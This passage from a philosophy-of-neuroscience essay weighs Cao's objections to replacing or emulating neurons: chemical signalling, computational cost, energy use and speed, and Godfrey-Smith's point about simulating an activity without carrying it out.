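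These arguments are strong objections to replacing a cell in a living brain with an ordinary chip. The electronic neuron that restored a lobster's rhythm exchanged electrical signals with its neighbours, but it could not release a neuropeptide or take up potassium. An engineer would need to add every such effect the surrounding tissue depended on.

These arguments are weaker against emulating a neuron inside a computer, where the neighbouring cells are simulated too. Simulated nitric oxide only has to affect simulated cells, so the modeller can represent it as a concentration that spreads and decays. Cao anticipates this reply and argues that simulating a single interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond takes an enormous amount of computation, so a simulation that needed this much detail could be impossible in practice. That would be decisive if the relevant chemistry had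 to be modelled molecule by molecule. If concentrations and average rates are enough, the objection becomes another version of the argument about how many details matter.

Energy and speed are also practical limits. A human brain uses about 20 watts, while Fugaku, the supercomputer that ran the model of the mouse cortex, uses about 30 million watts. A program that takes a minute to calculate one second of a neuron's activity can still predict the right spikes, but it is too slow to control a body or replace a living neuron. Godfrey-Smith's point about representing an activity without carrying it out matters most for whether a simulated brain would be conscious, and it gives no reason to expect the simulated neuron's spikes to be wrong.

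Cao mainly doubts that a copy could reproduce everything an animal's brain does under natural conditions. She accepts that a copy might not need plasticity if it only had to match a brain for a few hundred milliseconds. She is also agnostic or even optimistic about reproducing specific abilities under restricted conditions, where far fewer of the brain's properties matter.
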